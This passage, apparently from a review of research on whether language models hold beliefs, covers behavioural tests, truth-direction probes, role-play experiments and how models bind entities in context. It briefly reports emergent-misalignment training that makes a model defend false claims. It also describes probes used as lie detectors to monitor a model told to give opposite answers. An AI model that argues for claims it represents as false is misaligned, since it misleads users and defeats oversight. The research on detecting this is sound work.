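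Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested 12 models with sentences built from 200 simple propositions, such as "The side gate is closed". The researchers told the models that a speaker called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and asked whether it made sense. Taken together, the models accepted sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that" less often than coherent sentences and more often than contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences generally didn't make the models more likely to accept them.

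In another version, a teacher asks Robin to read a sentence from a worksheet and add a comment. This changed the models' acceptance by the following number of percentage points.

| Robin's sentence | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the worksheet sentence, then denies believing it | +53 | +40 |
| Says something coherent | +6 | +15 |
| Denies believing something that wasn't on the worksheet | −4 | +10 |

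The models therefore responded to what Robin was doing with the words. To test whether they inferred this from her state of mind, Zheng and colleagues described 12 situations and asked what she would say in each. Separately, they gave the models her words and asked which situation she might be in. A model that interpreted the odd sentence by reasoning about her state of mind should have named only situations in which it predicted she would say it. With reasoning switched on, models accepted between 27 and 58 per cent of the situations they had ruled out, depending on the model family.

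Judging from their written reasoning, the models seem to have reached their verdicts another way, by learning Moore's paradox as a fact about certain sentences. When the prompt gave no context, in about 70 per cent of the reasoning texts the models cited the paradox or a rule that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. Zheng and colleagues found no text containing an inference from Robin's evidence and beliefs to what she could assert.

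Reciting the rule is compatible with having beliefs, since philosophy students do both. The larger limitation is that the experiment tests how models apply the concept of belief to another speaker, Robin. A model could do this perfectly without believing anything, or do it badly and still have beliefs.

### Whether stated beliefs fit choices

Smolin and Wilder come closer to testing a model's own coherence by comparing its stated probabilities with its decisions. Suppose a bet wins r points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise. It is worth taking when the probability of disease is above 1/(r + 1). A model that puts the probability at 20 per cent should accept the bet when r is 9, where the threshold is 10 per cent, and refuse it when r is 2, where the threshold is 33 per cent. Smolin and Wilder posed the same decisions in two other ways, by stating the threshold outright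 and by saying that missing a case was r times as bad as a false alarm.

Weaker models often gave different answers to equivalent questions. Many needed a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. These differences had largely disappeared in the strongest model. For the best of the nine models, a single stated probability also gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power that Smolin and Wilder could get from all the model's other answers. These models' statements about a case were therefore a good guide to their choices.

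A further experiment tested which beliefs belong to a model and which to a particular conversation. Two models wrote several pieces of reasoning about the same case, and were then asked for a probability several times starting from each piece. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning the model started from. This partly supports treating each conversation as a separate believer, although evidence from one conversation still helped to predict answers in another.

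All of this concerns yes-or-no questions, for which one number summarises the belief. Either an inner sentence with a confidence level attached or a point in a space of probabilities could represent that number.

### How far behaviour can settle the matter

Friedman and Duede think that researchers who look for beliefs inside models should start from behaviour. Their main argument uses Bratman's distinction between belief and acceptance. For the length of a trial, a lawyer may accept that her client is innocent, and plan everything around it, without believing it. Both attitudes guide action and have to be fairly consistent, so a probe that finds the content "the client is innocent" marked as true can't show which attitude the system has. Behaviour can help distinguish them, because a change in the practical stakes alone should not change a belief but may change an acceptance, while new evidence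 should change the belief.

Another worry is that probes reflect the categories researchers bring to them. In the Othello studies, results differed greatly depending on whether researchers looked for black and white squares or for "mine" and "yours". Similarly, a probe meant to detect truth might instead detect what experts widely believe, if the two coincide in its training examples. Neuroscientists had a similar problem with weakly electric fish. They had mapped how the fish respond to electrical signals applied across the whole body, but they learned that prey produce much narrower signals only by watching the fish hunt. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

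This is a strong case for studying behaviour first, since a probe for belief has to be checked against something, but a weaker case for studying only behaviour. The network that scored 95.2 per cent seemed to have learned to compose rules, and one couldn't tell from its score alone that it couldn't apply f, g and f in turn. Friedman and Duede can fairly answer that a harder behavioural test exposed the problem. They ask for "severe" tests, which a system would almost certainly fail if it lacked the ability being tested.

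Even when a model passes a severe test, its internal representations could take more than one form. On a small set of questions, a table of possibilities and a set of inner sentences joined by AND and OR could always give identical answers. Willkomm and colleagues accept that their own method has this limit. They argue that behaviour can show that a network fails to apply rules systematically, but that showing it does apply them requires recovering the rules from its internal computations.

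How much this matters depends on the theory of belief. Friedman and Duede mostly want to know whether people can trust, predict and steer these systems, and they think much of that work can go ahead without deciding whether any of their internal representations are propositional. Rich enough behaviour could also satisfy a dispositionalist, but not a follower of Fodor.

Behaviour can still indicate what to look for inside a model. The opposite effects of distance suggested that models had two mechanisms for putting things in order, and Russin and colleagues tested this in Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that encoded positions in a familiar order made the model worse at familiar comparisons but didn't harm the answers it reached by written reasoning. Disabling 32 of the attention components that read the premises harmed those answers but not the familiar comparisons.

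## Decoding studies: whether a truth direction marks an attitude or a proposition

Researchers looking for beliefs inside language models have often looked for a consistent difference between a model's activations on true statements and on false ones. They have found such differences many times, often along a single direction, which they call a truth direction. If a model marked whatever it believed in this way, the mark would serve part of the function of Fodor's belief box. It would not serve all of it, because a belief box also holds sentences and a position along one direction is only a number.

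### How researchers find a truth direction

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, started with 1,594 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false. They ran each through Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, and recorded the activation vector at the final full stop, the only position where the vector can depend on the whole sentence.

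They then fitted a linear probe to 70 per cent of the vectors. If h is the vector for a statement and μ is the average of the training vectors, the probe estimates the probability that the statement is true as

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The dot product is the statement's score, and σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes about 0.88, and a score of −2 becomes about 0.12. Fitting adjusts the entries of w until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, and the resulting w is the truth direction.

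Researchers usually measure a probe's success by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and random guessing gives 0.5. At 0, every true statement scores below every false one, so the probe separates the two perfectly but in the wrong direction.

### One score for two propositions

Suppose a model's vectors have three entries and, after we subtract μ, the vector for "Paris is in France" is (2, 0, 1) and the one for "Rome is in Italy" is (0, 2, −1). If the truth direction is (1, 1, 0), both statements score 2 and the probe gives both a probability of 0.88, so the score doesn't distinguish one statement from the other.

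The Paris and Rome vectors have the same component along the truth direction, (1, 1, 0). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1, 1) for Paris and (−1, 1, −1) for Rome. Any information about which city is in which country must therefore be in these remainders, or at earlier word positions that later layers can still use.

This is easy to overlook in an experiment because the researcher chose the sentence and knows what the score is about. If she instead recorded a score of 2 while a model was working through a long task, she might conclude that the model was treating something as true, but she couldn't tell what. In Chalmers's earthquake example, we know what a system represents but not whether it is recording an earthquake or aiming to cause one. A truth direction leaves us with the opposite problem, and we need a different kind of probe to decode the proposition itself.

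### What a high score might mean

Even when we know which proposition a score concerns, we can interpret the score in at least four ways.

| Reading | What a high score for "Paris is in France" would mean | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | The model itself takes Paris to be in France. | The score is high for claims that the model merely supposes or finds in a story. |
| Property of being true | The model classifies the statement as true, as it might classify it as German. | The score guides the model even when nothing depends on classifying statements. |
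| Proxy | The statement is plausible, widely believed or likely to win assent. | The score follows the truth where truth and the proxy come apart. |
| Structured state | One part of the vector marks a proposition that another part specifies. | Researchers can't change the mark without changing the content, or attach it to another content. |

The first two readings are easy to confuse. A dog can believe that there is food in its bowl without classifying any statement as true, and someone marking a quiz on Greek myths can classify "Zeus is the father of Athena" as true without believing that either existed. If the score reflects endorsement, changing it should affect how the model uses the claim, such as which country's trains it searches for, even when nobody has asked whether anything is true.

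The structured reading is compatible with the endorsement reading. It concerns the form of the state, and it is the reading that would interest a follower of Fodor, because the belief box pairs a role with a content in a similar way.

### Early directions and the word "not"

*The Geometry of Truth* (2023), by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, reported that sufficiently large language models represent the truth of statements linearly. Its simplest probe, the mass-mean probe, subtracts the average vector for false statements from the average for true ones. Such probes worked on new subjects, which was the most striking evidence for linear representation. Garg (2026) collects some of the published scores in *How High Is 0.6?*. Probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified 97 per cent of statements about Spanish words and their English translations, in versions of Llama 2 with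 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. But probes trained on statements about cities and tested on the same statements with "not" inserted got 75 per cent right in the smaller model and 37 per cent in the larger one, which is worse than guessing.

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found the same weakness in nonlinear probes that Azaria and Mitchell had designed. They rebuilt the probes for a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At the last layer, a probe trained on other subjects classified 83 per cent of scientific statements correctly, but only 41 per cent of negated ones. Accuracy on the negated statements rose only to 53 per cent when they added the original versions of those statements, and negations from another subject, to the training data.

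They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs such as "The earth is flat" and "The earth is not flat". If the probe gives the two statements probabilities p⁺ and p⁻, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when one of them is near 0, which stops the probe from giving every sentence 0.5. But a probe that gave 1 to every sentence without "not" and 0 to every sentence with it would make both terms zero but be right only about half the time. At the last layer, Levinstein and Herrmann's probes gave sentences without a negation 0.97 on average and negated sentences 0.04, and their accuracy was 55 per cent.

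A better technique might avoid this failure, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that coherence can't single out truth. The probability that a claim is both true and commonly believed, and the probability that it is either false or not commonly believed, also add up to 1. Labels don't solve the problem either, because researchers can confidently label only uncontroversial statements, and nearly every uncontroversial truth is also widely believed, easy to check online and acceptable to say.

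Another problem is that training rewards the probe for classifying statements correctly, whether or not the model believes them. Levinstein and Herrmann compare this to forecasting share prices with the help of an uncle whose tips are always wrong. The forecaster can do very well by reversing every tip, but the forecasts are not the uncle's beliefs.

In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failures on negation by proposing two directions. In their model, the vector for a statement is roughly

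μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for statements of its kind, τ is 1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and p is 1 if it is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The general direction t_G separates true from false whether or not the statement contains a "not". The direction t_P also separates them, but the other way round for negated statements.

Suppose t_G is (1, 0) and t_P is (0, 2), and ignore μ. True affirmative statements are then at (1, 2) and false ones at (−1, −2), so a mass-mean probe trained on them points along (1, 2). True negated statements are at (1, −2), which scores 1 − 4 = −3, and false negated statements score 3, so the probe gets every negation backwards. If t_G and t_P were equally long, the probe would give all negations the same score, and if t_G were longer, it would get them right. A probe can therefore fail on negations even if the model has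 a general truth direction, because the probe didn't isolate that direction.

### Better models, later layers and harder statements

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that the fault lay more in the models than in the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics in eight Llama models and tested them on the negations. The probes failed on all six topics in the least capable models, Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They succeeded on four in the 13-billion-parameter versions and in Llama-3.1-8B, and on all six in the best model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Success meant only an AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, but the trend is fairly good evidence that better models represent truth in a way that depends less on wording.

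How well a probe handles negation also depends on the layer. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on simple statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 it separated new statements of the same kind almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 its AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. By the middle layers it handled negations well. The two directions that Bürger's team described explain the change. At layer 7, the direction that reverses under negation accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 per cent. The two were equal at layer 12, where Bürger's team had looked, and after that the general direction dominated. Early layers can't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, however, because those came from probes on the last few layers of their model.

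Poulis and colleagues then made the statements harder. The probe trained on simple statements about cities still worked for two such statements joined by "and". It also worked for "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can assess by checking two facts without really counting. With five cities in the list, its performance fell sharply. A probe trained on the two-city lists did little better than chance on the five-city lists (AUROC 0.57), while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Probes trained on arithmetic statements with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also worked much less well on statements with two or three.

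These models had at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers didn't check whether the models could answer the counting questions. A model that can't count five cities in a single pass has no correct verdict for a truth direction to mark, so the failure may reflect the model's counting more than how it represents truth. The harder statements were also longer.

Another of their results is harder to reconcile with a single mark of belief. When they put "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement about a city, the truth direction was almost at right angles to the one they found without the question. Asking people about Paris doesn't change what they believe about it. The question also made the directions more uniform across subjects, and probes trained on arithmetic transferred better to facts about cities. This fits the idea that the model classifies statements as correct when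 the task calls for it, though the model might instead represent a belief differently when it is about to report that belief.

*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) applies Herrmann and Levinstein's four requirements to linear probes and reports the most favourable results. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering their activations along the probes' directions reliably changed their behaviour, which is evidence of use. Coherence was moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results were best for individual attention heads, the separate units that move information within a layer. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have propositional attitudes on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

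That conclusion is reasonable on such accounts, but it doesn't decide between the readings. Steering shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but a model steered to treat a claim as more plausible would presumably change its answers too. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures inside a model to be approximately coherent, so a moderate coherence score rules out few of them.

### What word associations can explain

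Bao and colleagues tested whether the truth direction was an artifact of their probes. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and retrained the probes. The AUROCs, which had all been 1, fell to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the direction comes from the model's training. But random weights also remove what the model learned about which words tend to occur together, so the test does not rule out that the probes were detecting those patterns.

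Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, measured how much a probe can decode from such associations alone. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. Barenholtz averaged the static vectors of the words in each name or sentence, ignoring their order, and repeated several published studies with these averages in place of a language model's activations. A linear probe on these averages explained 50 to 59 per cent of the variation in the coordinates of about 6,700 places, compared with 88 to 91 per cent for Llama 2. The figure was 79 per cent when each place had its own static vector instead of an average of the words in its name. Static vectors also separated descriptions of pain from similar sentences about fear or sadness, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. So decoding a property from a model doesn't by itself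 show that the model represents the property more richly than a table of word associations does.

Barenholtz didn't test truth, and there is reason to expect averaged word vectors to do worse on it. Consider the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Rome is in Italy" and the false statements "Paris is in Italy" and "Rome is in France". A linear probe on averaged word vectors in effect adds up a contribution from each word. Together, the two true statements contain the same words as the two false ones, so both pairs must have the same total score. The probe therefore can't score both true statements above both false ones. A linear probe can succeed only if an earlier step compares the city with the country, which a transformer's layers can do.

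They may still be comparing only how strongly the two names are associated. Negation is a good test, because "Paris is not in Australia" is true although the two names are weakly associated, and "Paris is not in France" is false although the association is strong. A probe that read association would get negations backwards, as the probes did in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The probes succeeded in later layers, which association does not explain.

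As a control, Garg trained a classifier using only short sequences of letters and words from the statements. It was near chance on most of the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*, but 97 to 99 per cent accurate on comparisons of numbers, since a sentence that begins with a large number and continues "is larger than" is usually true. When Garg trained it on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", where a large first number usually makes the sentence false, it got everything wrong. The published probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 7 per cent right on the same test, so it had apparently relied on something similar. But the wording classifier was at chance on the Spanish translations, where the probes had reached 97 per cent, so clues in the wording can't explain the probes' transfer to Spanish.

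### Role-play

Role-play can separate truth from what a speaker would say. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had Llama 3.3 70B role-play 15 historical figures, including Darwin. For each figure, they wrote false statements the person would have accepted, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, and others on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They set the scale so that ordinary false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

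The researchers scored each statement with a probe. They also had the model assert the statement, challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and asked it questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table shows three kinds of training. The first used 300 answers in character, and the second used a more thorough method called Open Character Training. The third produced "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. For the third, the change in score is for a different set of false claims, such as denials of historical atrocities.

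| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

If the score measured what the current speaker would agree to, a convincing Darwin should have pushed the aether close to 1. After training on answers in character, the model spoke as its character about 98 per cent of the time when asked who it was, but the score rose by only 0.05. Sturgeon and colleagues also found a direction that separated the claims a character would accept from those it would reject, and it was almost exactly at right angles to the truth direction. This is strong evidence against expected assent as the whole explanation. (There was a small effect in that direction, because playing a part lowered the scores of claims the character would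 have accepted less than the scores of those it would have rejected.)

Plausibility is harder to rule out. Claims that people used to believe scored 0.43 on average after the first kind of training, so they had apparently scored nearly 0.4 before it, well above ordinary falsehoods. Many old books assert that the aether exists, for example, so the probe may partly be measuring how often people have asserted a claim.

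On the endorsement reading, a model should defend high-scoring claims more often than low-scoring ones. The models did so, but the link was weak. Among the role-playing models, the share of claims defended rose from about 7 per cent at one standard deviation below the average score to 27 per cent at one standard deviation above it. Open Character Training also made the model defend its claims about as often as emergent misalignment did, while raising their scores less than half as much. A general tendency to defend claims doesn't explain this, because the same model defended only 13.5 per cent of the claims its character would have rejected. Either its commitment to the character's beliefs depended partly on something the probe didn't measure, or it had learned to argue for claims it still represented as false.

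### Context and the origin of the direction

Schouten and colleagues (2025), cited by Poulis and colleagues, showed that putting a premise before a statement can also change a probe's score for it. If the premise is evidence, the change is consistent with the direction marking endorsement, since beliefs should respond to evidence. A mere supposition shouldn't change what the model endorses, so a researcher could compare "A reliable atlas shows that the town is in Italy" with "Suppose, for the sake of argument, that the town is in Italy". If both raised the score of "The town is in Italy" equally, the direction would be tracking truth within the context, whatever the model's own attitude.

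*Not One Belief* (2026) fitted a probe to a model's first answers and applied it unchanged after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's score followed the answer the model settled on. This could mean that the model had changed its mind, or that the probe was detecting which answer the model was about to give. The role-playing models are some evidence against the second explanation, since they asserted things that still scored as false, but that evidence comes from different models and probes.

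Further training can also change the score in ways that depend on a claim's content. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction to Qwen3-32B and applied it unchanged to copies of the model trained on texts about different "worlds". In all 12 testable cases, negating the claims of a copy's own world lowered their scores, while negating the claims of the worlds it rejected raised theirs. Familiar vocabulary can't explain this, because a claim and its negation share nearly all their words.

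In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why training would produce a truth direction. True statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, so a model that distinguishes the two can predict text better. They trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern. It memorised individual facts within a few steps but learned to separate true from false statements only much later, after which its predictions improved.

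If large models acquire the direction in the same way, its function is at least partly to indicate what kind of text the model is processing. That is closer to classifying statements as true than to believing them. A model could use the direction to continue an unreliable text with more falsehoods while still representing them as false, which is roughly what the role-playing models did. But to classify the text, the model must first check its statements against stored facts, and those facts may be better candidates for the model's standing beliefs than the direction is.

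### Separating the mark from the content

On the structured reading, the same content should be able to carry different marks. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B on stories in which a character may be wrong. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. They added the statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" to each version and trained probes on the model's attention heads. Probes on many heads could detect whether the statement was true in the story. Probes on most heads were at chance on whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80 per cent of the time. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for "Noor believes it, but it is false" raised the model's score on questions about false beliefs from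 33 to 66 per cent, while a random shift had no effect.

Noor is fictional, so the model presumably doesn't believe there is almond milk in her pitcher. A probe can therefore decode "true" from a model that is only following a story. This is the clearest evidence that a probe can decode a claim's truth value without showing that the model endorses the claim.

*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* reports that in three models, including Mistral-7B, the same part of the activations carried a value such as "blue" whether the question was about a character's belief or about reality. A separate "router" selected which of the two the question asked for. Moving the value part from one kind of question into the other shifted the answer 87 to 95 per cent of the way to the transferred value, against a baseline of 3 per cent. The router's components did not transfer this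 way.

This resembles a single inner symbol that can appear in more than one box. But the shared part is a value such as a colour, not a proposition, and the router separates a character's view from the facts of a story. To support the structured reading of the model's own beliefs, researchers would need to find one representation of "Paris is in France" that keeps its form whether the model believes, supposes or doubts the claim.

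### What transfer across logical forms shows

Bao and colleagues also trained probes on simple statements in Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". All the probes did better than chance on both, and on three of the six topics they did notably better with "and". These results don't require the model to work out compound statements from their parts according to the meaning of the connective. They could also arise if each true statement added 1 to a compound's score and each false one subtracted 1, whichever connective joined them.

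| A | B | Score | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 2 | True | True |
| True | False | 0 | False | True |
| False | True | 0 | False | True |
| False | False | −2 | False | False |

The only true case with "and" scores 2, above all the false ones, and the only false case with "or" scores −2, below all the true ones, so the AUROC is 1 for both. A model could therefore pass both tests while treating "and" and "or" as the same word. A better test would mix "and" and "or" statements, each with one true and one false part. These should score as false when joined by "and" and as true when joined by "or".

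Transfer to negated sentences is more informative, because adding up contributions from the parts of a sentence can't reverse the result. A probe that gives "Paris is not in France" a low score in the later layers is detecting something the model has computed from both the "not" and the rest of the sentence. The model could do this without an inner sentence that has NOT in front of it. It could compute one number for how well the city and country match and another for whether there is a "not", then multiply them, but this method would fail on a sentence in which "not" applies to only one of two clauses.

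The counting results suggest that the method these small models use doesn't extend to more complex compounds. The network that could apply f and g but not f, g and f in turn had a similar limit. Both results are weaker evidence about larger models.

None of these tests shows an inference, since each measures the truth value of a finished statement. A model with Fodor's kind of structure would use the same state for A when it assesses A alone and when it assesses "A and B". If researchers changed that state from true to false, the score for "A and B" should fall only if B was true, and the score for "A or B" only if B was false.

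## Intervention studies: how models bind the parts of a proposition given in the text

A language model that reads "Greg lives in Italy, Anna lives in Peru" has to keep track of who lives where, a task known as the binding problem. If its activations recorded only that the text mentions Greg, Anna, Italy and Peru, it could only guess where Greg lives. These pairs are new to the model, so they can't be in its weights and must be recorded in its activations. Short invented texts therefore suit the search for propositions with parts. Researchers know which propositions the model needs to represent, and they can change one part at a time and see how this affects the answer.

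Early evidence came from two transformers, BART and T5. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) reported that a linear probe could read each entity's current properties and relations from the activations, and that editing the activations changed the generated text in predictable ways. But the probe tested the activations against an encoding of a complete sentence, such as one about a beaker's contents. This test could show that a model represented the proposition, but not how the model joined its parts.

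### Binding by adding tags

According to Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, the model gives each pair a tag, which they call a binding ID. Greg and Italy get the first tag, and Anna and Peru get the second. To answer a question about Greg, the model looks for the country whose tag matches his. Each tag is a vector, and the model attaches it by simple addition:

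activation at "Greg" = Greg + first name tag

activation at "Italy" = Italy + first country tag

Addition failed for John and Mary in the earlier example because the network summed everything into one vector. Here each word keeps its own position in the text, so Greg's tag never mixes with Anna's, and the model doesn't need tensor products.

Feng and Steinhardt tested binding in a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model. A typical text placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. They replaced the activations at the name of the first person's country with those from a text about other people and places. The model then named the capital of the substituted country for the first person and still answered correctly about the second.

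Next they changed only the tags. They averaged the activations at the second country over many texts and subtracted the average for the first country. This cancels out the particular countries and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country and subtracting it from the second should swap their tags, so that in the example text Greg would live in Peru. They did the same for names. The table shows how often the model still gave the original, correct answer.

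| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Exchange the country tags | 0% | 3% |
| Exchange the name tags | 0% | 1% |
| Exchange both | 97% | 99% |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most informative because it shows that two changes cancel out when combined, even though each ruins the answers on its own. This would be expected if the model only checks whether the tags match. If the changes ruined the answers by damaging the activations, combining them would not restore the answers.

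The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, the model answered 88 per cent of questions correctly when the researchers replaced its tags with ones estimated from the same task. Tags estimated from a task about coloured shapes gave 71 per cent, while random vectors gave 31 per cent, about the same as guessing. Every sufficiently large model in two families used such tags, and they worked better in larger models. But one question-answering task involved a different mechanism, so tags aren't the only way models bind. Feng and Steinhardt write that a model "believes" a text when its answers fit that text, and add in a footnote that this is only shorthand.

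### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to decode whole propositions from Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Given the example text, their method first checks every word position for a name and for a country. The name probe has a direction for each name and picks the one with the highest dot product with the activation, or no name if all the products are too low. The method then compares the activation at "Italy" with those at "Greg" and "Anna", using only the 50 dimensions, out of 5,120, that best capture the tags. The activation at "Italy" should be more similar to the one at "Greg", so the method should output LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

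The researchers fitted the probes to template sentences about two people, each with a country, a job and a favourite food. The probes recovered all six propositions from 97 per cent of new template texts, 55 per cent of short stories and 26 per cent of Spanish translations of the stories. Most of the individual propositions were right even in Spanish. The probes never recovered all six when the researchers compared activations in 50 random dimensions instead, so the pairing information comes from the part of the activations that carries the tags.

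The probes were most useful when the model answered badly. After the instruction "Always answer the opposite", the model's answers gave all six propositions correctly for only 7 per cent of template texts, while the probes decoded all six correctly for 98 per cent. If a model names Peru when someone asks about Greg, such a probe could help show whether it has confused two people or is following an instruction to mislead. However, gender stereotypes also affected the pairings that the probes decoded, for example when a text described a female chief executive, though less than they affected the model's answers.

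The method never reads the relation "lives in" from the activations. In these texts, countries appeared only as places where people lived and foods only as things they liked, so the researchers could fill in the relation from the kind of word. Given "Greg is afraid of Italy", the method would presumably still produce LivesIn(Greg, Italy). It also struggled with texts about three people, because the similarity scores didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

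### A grid of entities and relations

Suppose the running text becomes "Greg was born in Spain and lives in Italy. Anna was born in Japan and lives in Peru." A single tag could group Spain and Italy with Greg, but wouldn't show which is his birthplace. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, report that models handle such texts with two indices, one for the entity and one for the relation. Together the indices pick out a cell in a grid:

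| | Relation 1 (born in) | Relation 2 (lives in) |
|---|---|---|
| Entity 1 (Greg) | Spain | Italy |
| Entity 2 (Anna) | Japan | Peru |

To find the grid, they generated 1,000 short stories in each of five domains, such as cities and jobs. Each story had three entities and four relations, which gave 12 words to place in the grid. They recorded the activation at each of these words in the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and labelled it with the word's two indices. Italy, for example, would be labelled (1, 2). They then used partial least squares, a regression method that finds the few directions along which activations and labels vary together most. Two to five directions were enough to predict both indices almost perfectly. When they plotted the words along the best two directions, the points formed a rough grid. Qwen3-8B gave similar results.

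A good fit alone doesn't show that the model uses a grid, because the researchers supplied the indices as labels. So they moved activations around in it. If W is the matrix that reads a grid position from an activation h, then this formula moves h towards a chosen point p:

h* = h + α Wᵀ(p − W h)

Here W h is the current grid position, p − W h is the step needed to reach p, and Wᵀ turns that step into a change to the full activation. The number α sets how much of the step to take. Moving Italy from (1, 2) to (2, 2) requires the step (1, 0), which changes the entity but not the relation.

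The questions were analogies, such as "given like Greg to Italy, Anna to?" for the running text, where the answer is Peru. The question doesn't contain "lives in", so the model has to infer the relation from the example. Dai and colleagues moved the activation at an answer word towards 10,000 different points on the grid. The model's score for that word was highest while the activation stayed in the word's own cell, and it fell smoothly as the activation moved away. In a separate test, pushing activations harder along the grid's directions greatly reduced the model's accuracy, while pushing them along random directions had little or no effect.

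They also altered the question instead of the answer word. In "given like Greg to Spain, Anna to?", the right answer is Japan. Shifting the relation index at "Spain" from 1 to 2 should make Peru more likely, and shifts of this kind did lower the original answer's score and raise the score of the answer in the neighbouring cell. Shifting the entity index at the queried name had the corresponding effect. The model therefore seems to take the relation from one word and the entity from another, combine them, and retrieve the answer in that cell. This is much closer to using a proposition's structure than anything a truth direction can show.

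### Position, variable or pointer

The indices follow the order in which a text introduces things, but they seem to record more than word position. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the model's position information, in effect swapping the two names, its answers hardly changed. In "Greg and Laura live in Peru and Italy respectively", the similarity scores grouped Greg with Peru even though Laura's name stands between them.

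Dai and colleagues kept the order of relations for the first entity and shuffled it for the others. Suppose Greg's birthplace comes before his residence, but Anna's residence comes before her birthplace. If the index recorded word order within each person's description, Peru would now have relation index 1. But the grid kept its shape, and a grid fitted to shuffled texts accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation in the original indices. The relation index therefore depends on the relation itself, and relations are numbered in the order they first appear in the text.

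Grid position may even carry some of the relation's meaning. In one text, Bob works as a coach, serves as an editor, hates being a guard and dislikes being a student. Coach and editor had similar grid positions, and so did guard and student, which one wouldn't expect if the positions were arbitrary serial numbers.

Position still plays some part. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and concluded that models combine three ways of finding a word: by its place in the list, by the word it is paired with, and by a direct pointer to the word itself. An experiment with two short sentences can't easily separate these, because all three lead to the same answer.

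The tags resemble variables in algebra, because the same tag works with any name or country. Feng and colleagues also found that different expressions for the same person share a tag, much as a variable keeps its value when it appears again. But the model uses the tags more like pointers, to help it find information stored elsewhere. The tags are also temporary. Greg has the first tag in this text and might have the second in the next, so the tag can't be the lasting symbol for Greg that a follower of Fodor would want in a standing belief. Only the part of the activation that represents Greg himself could be that symbol.

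### Looking back for what a character believes

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues) found that a model also uses pointers in a harder task. The researchers gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct stories in which two characters each change the state of an object, sometimes without knowing what the other has done. For example, Greg might fill a mug with tea while Anna, in another room, fills a jug with milk. Greg doesn't see Anna do this, so the question of what he believes is in the jug has a different answer from the question of what is actually in it.

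The model binds each character to an object and its state, and retrieves the state only when a question requires it. Prakash and colleagues call this mechanism a lookback. One copy of a tag stays with the stored information, and another reaches the later position where the model needs that information. Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward, so the model doesn't have to select what is relevant before it processes the question.

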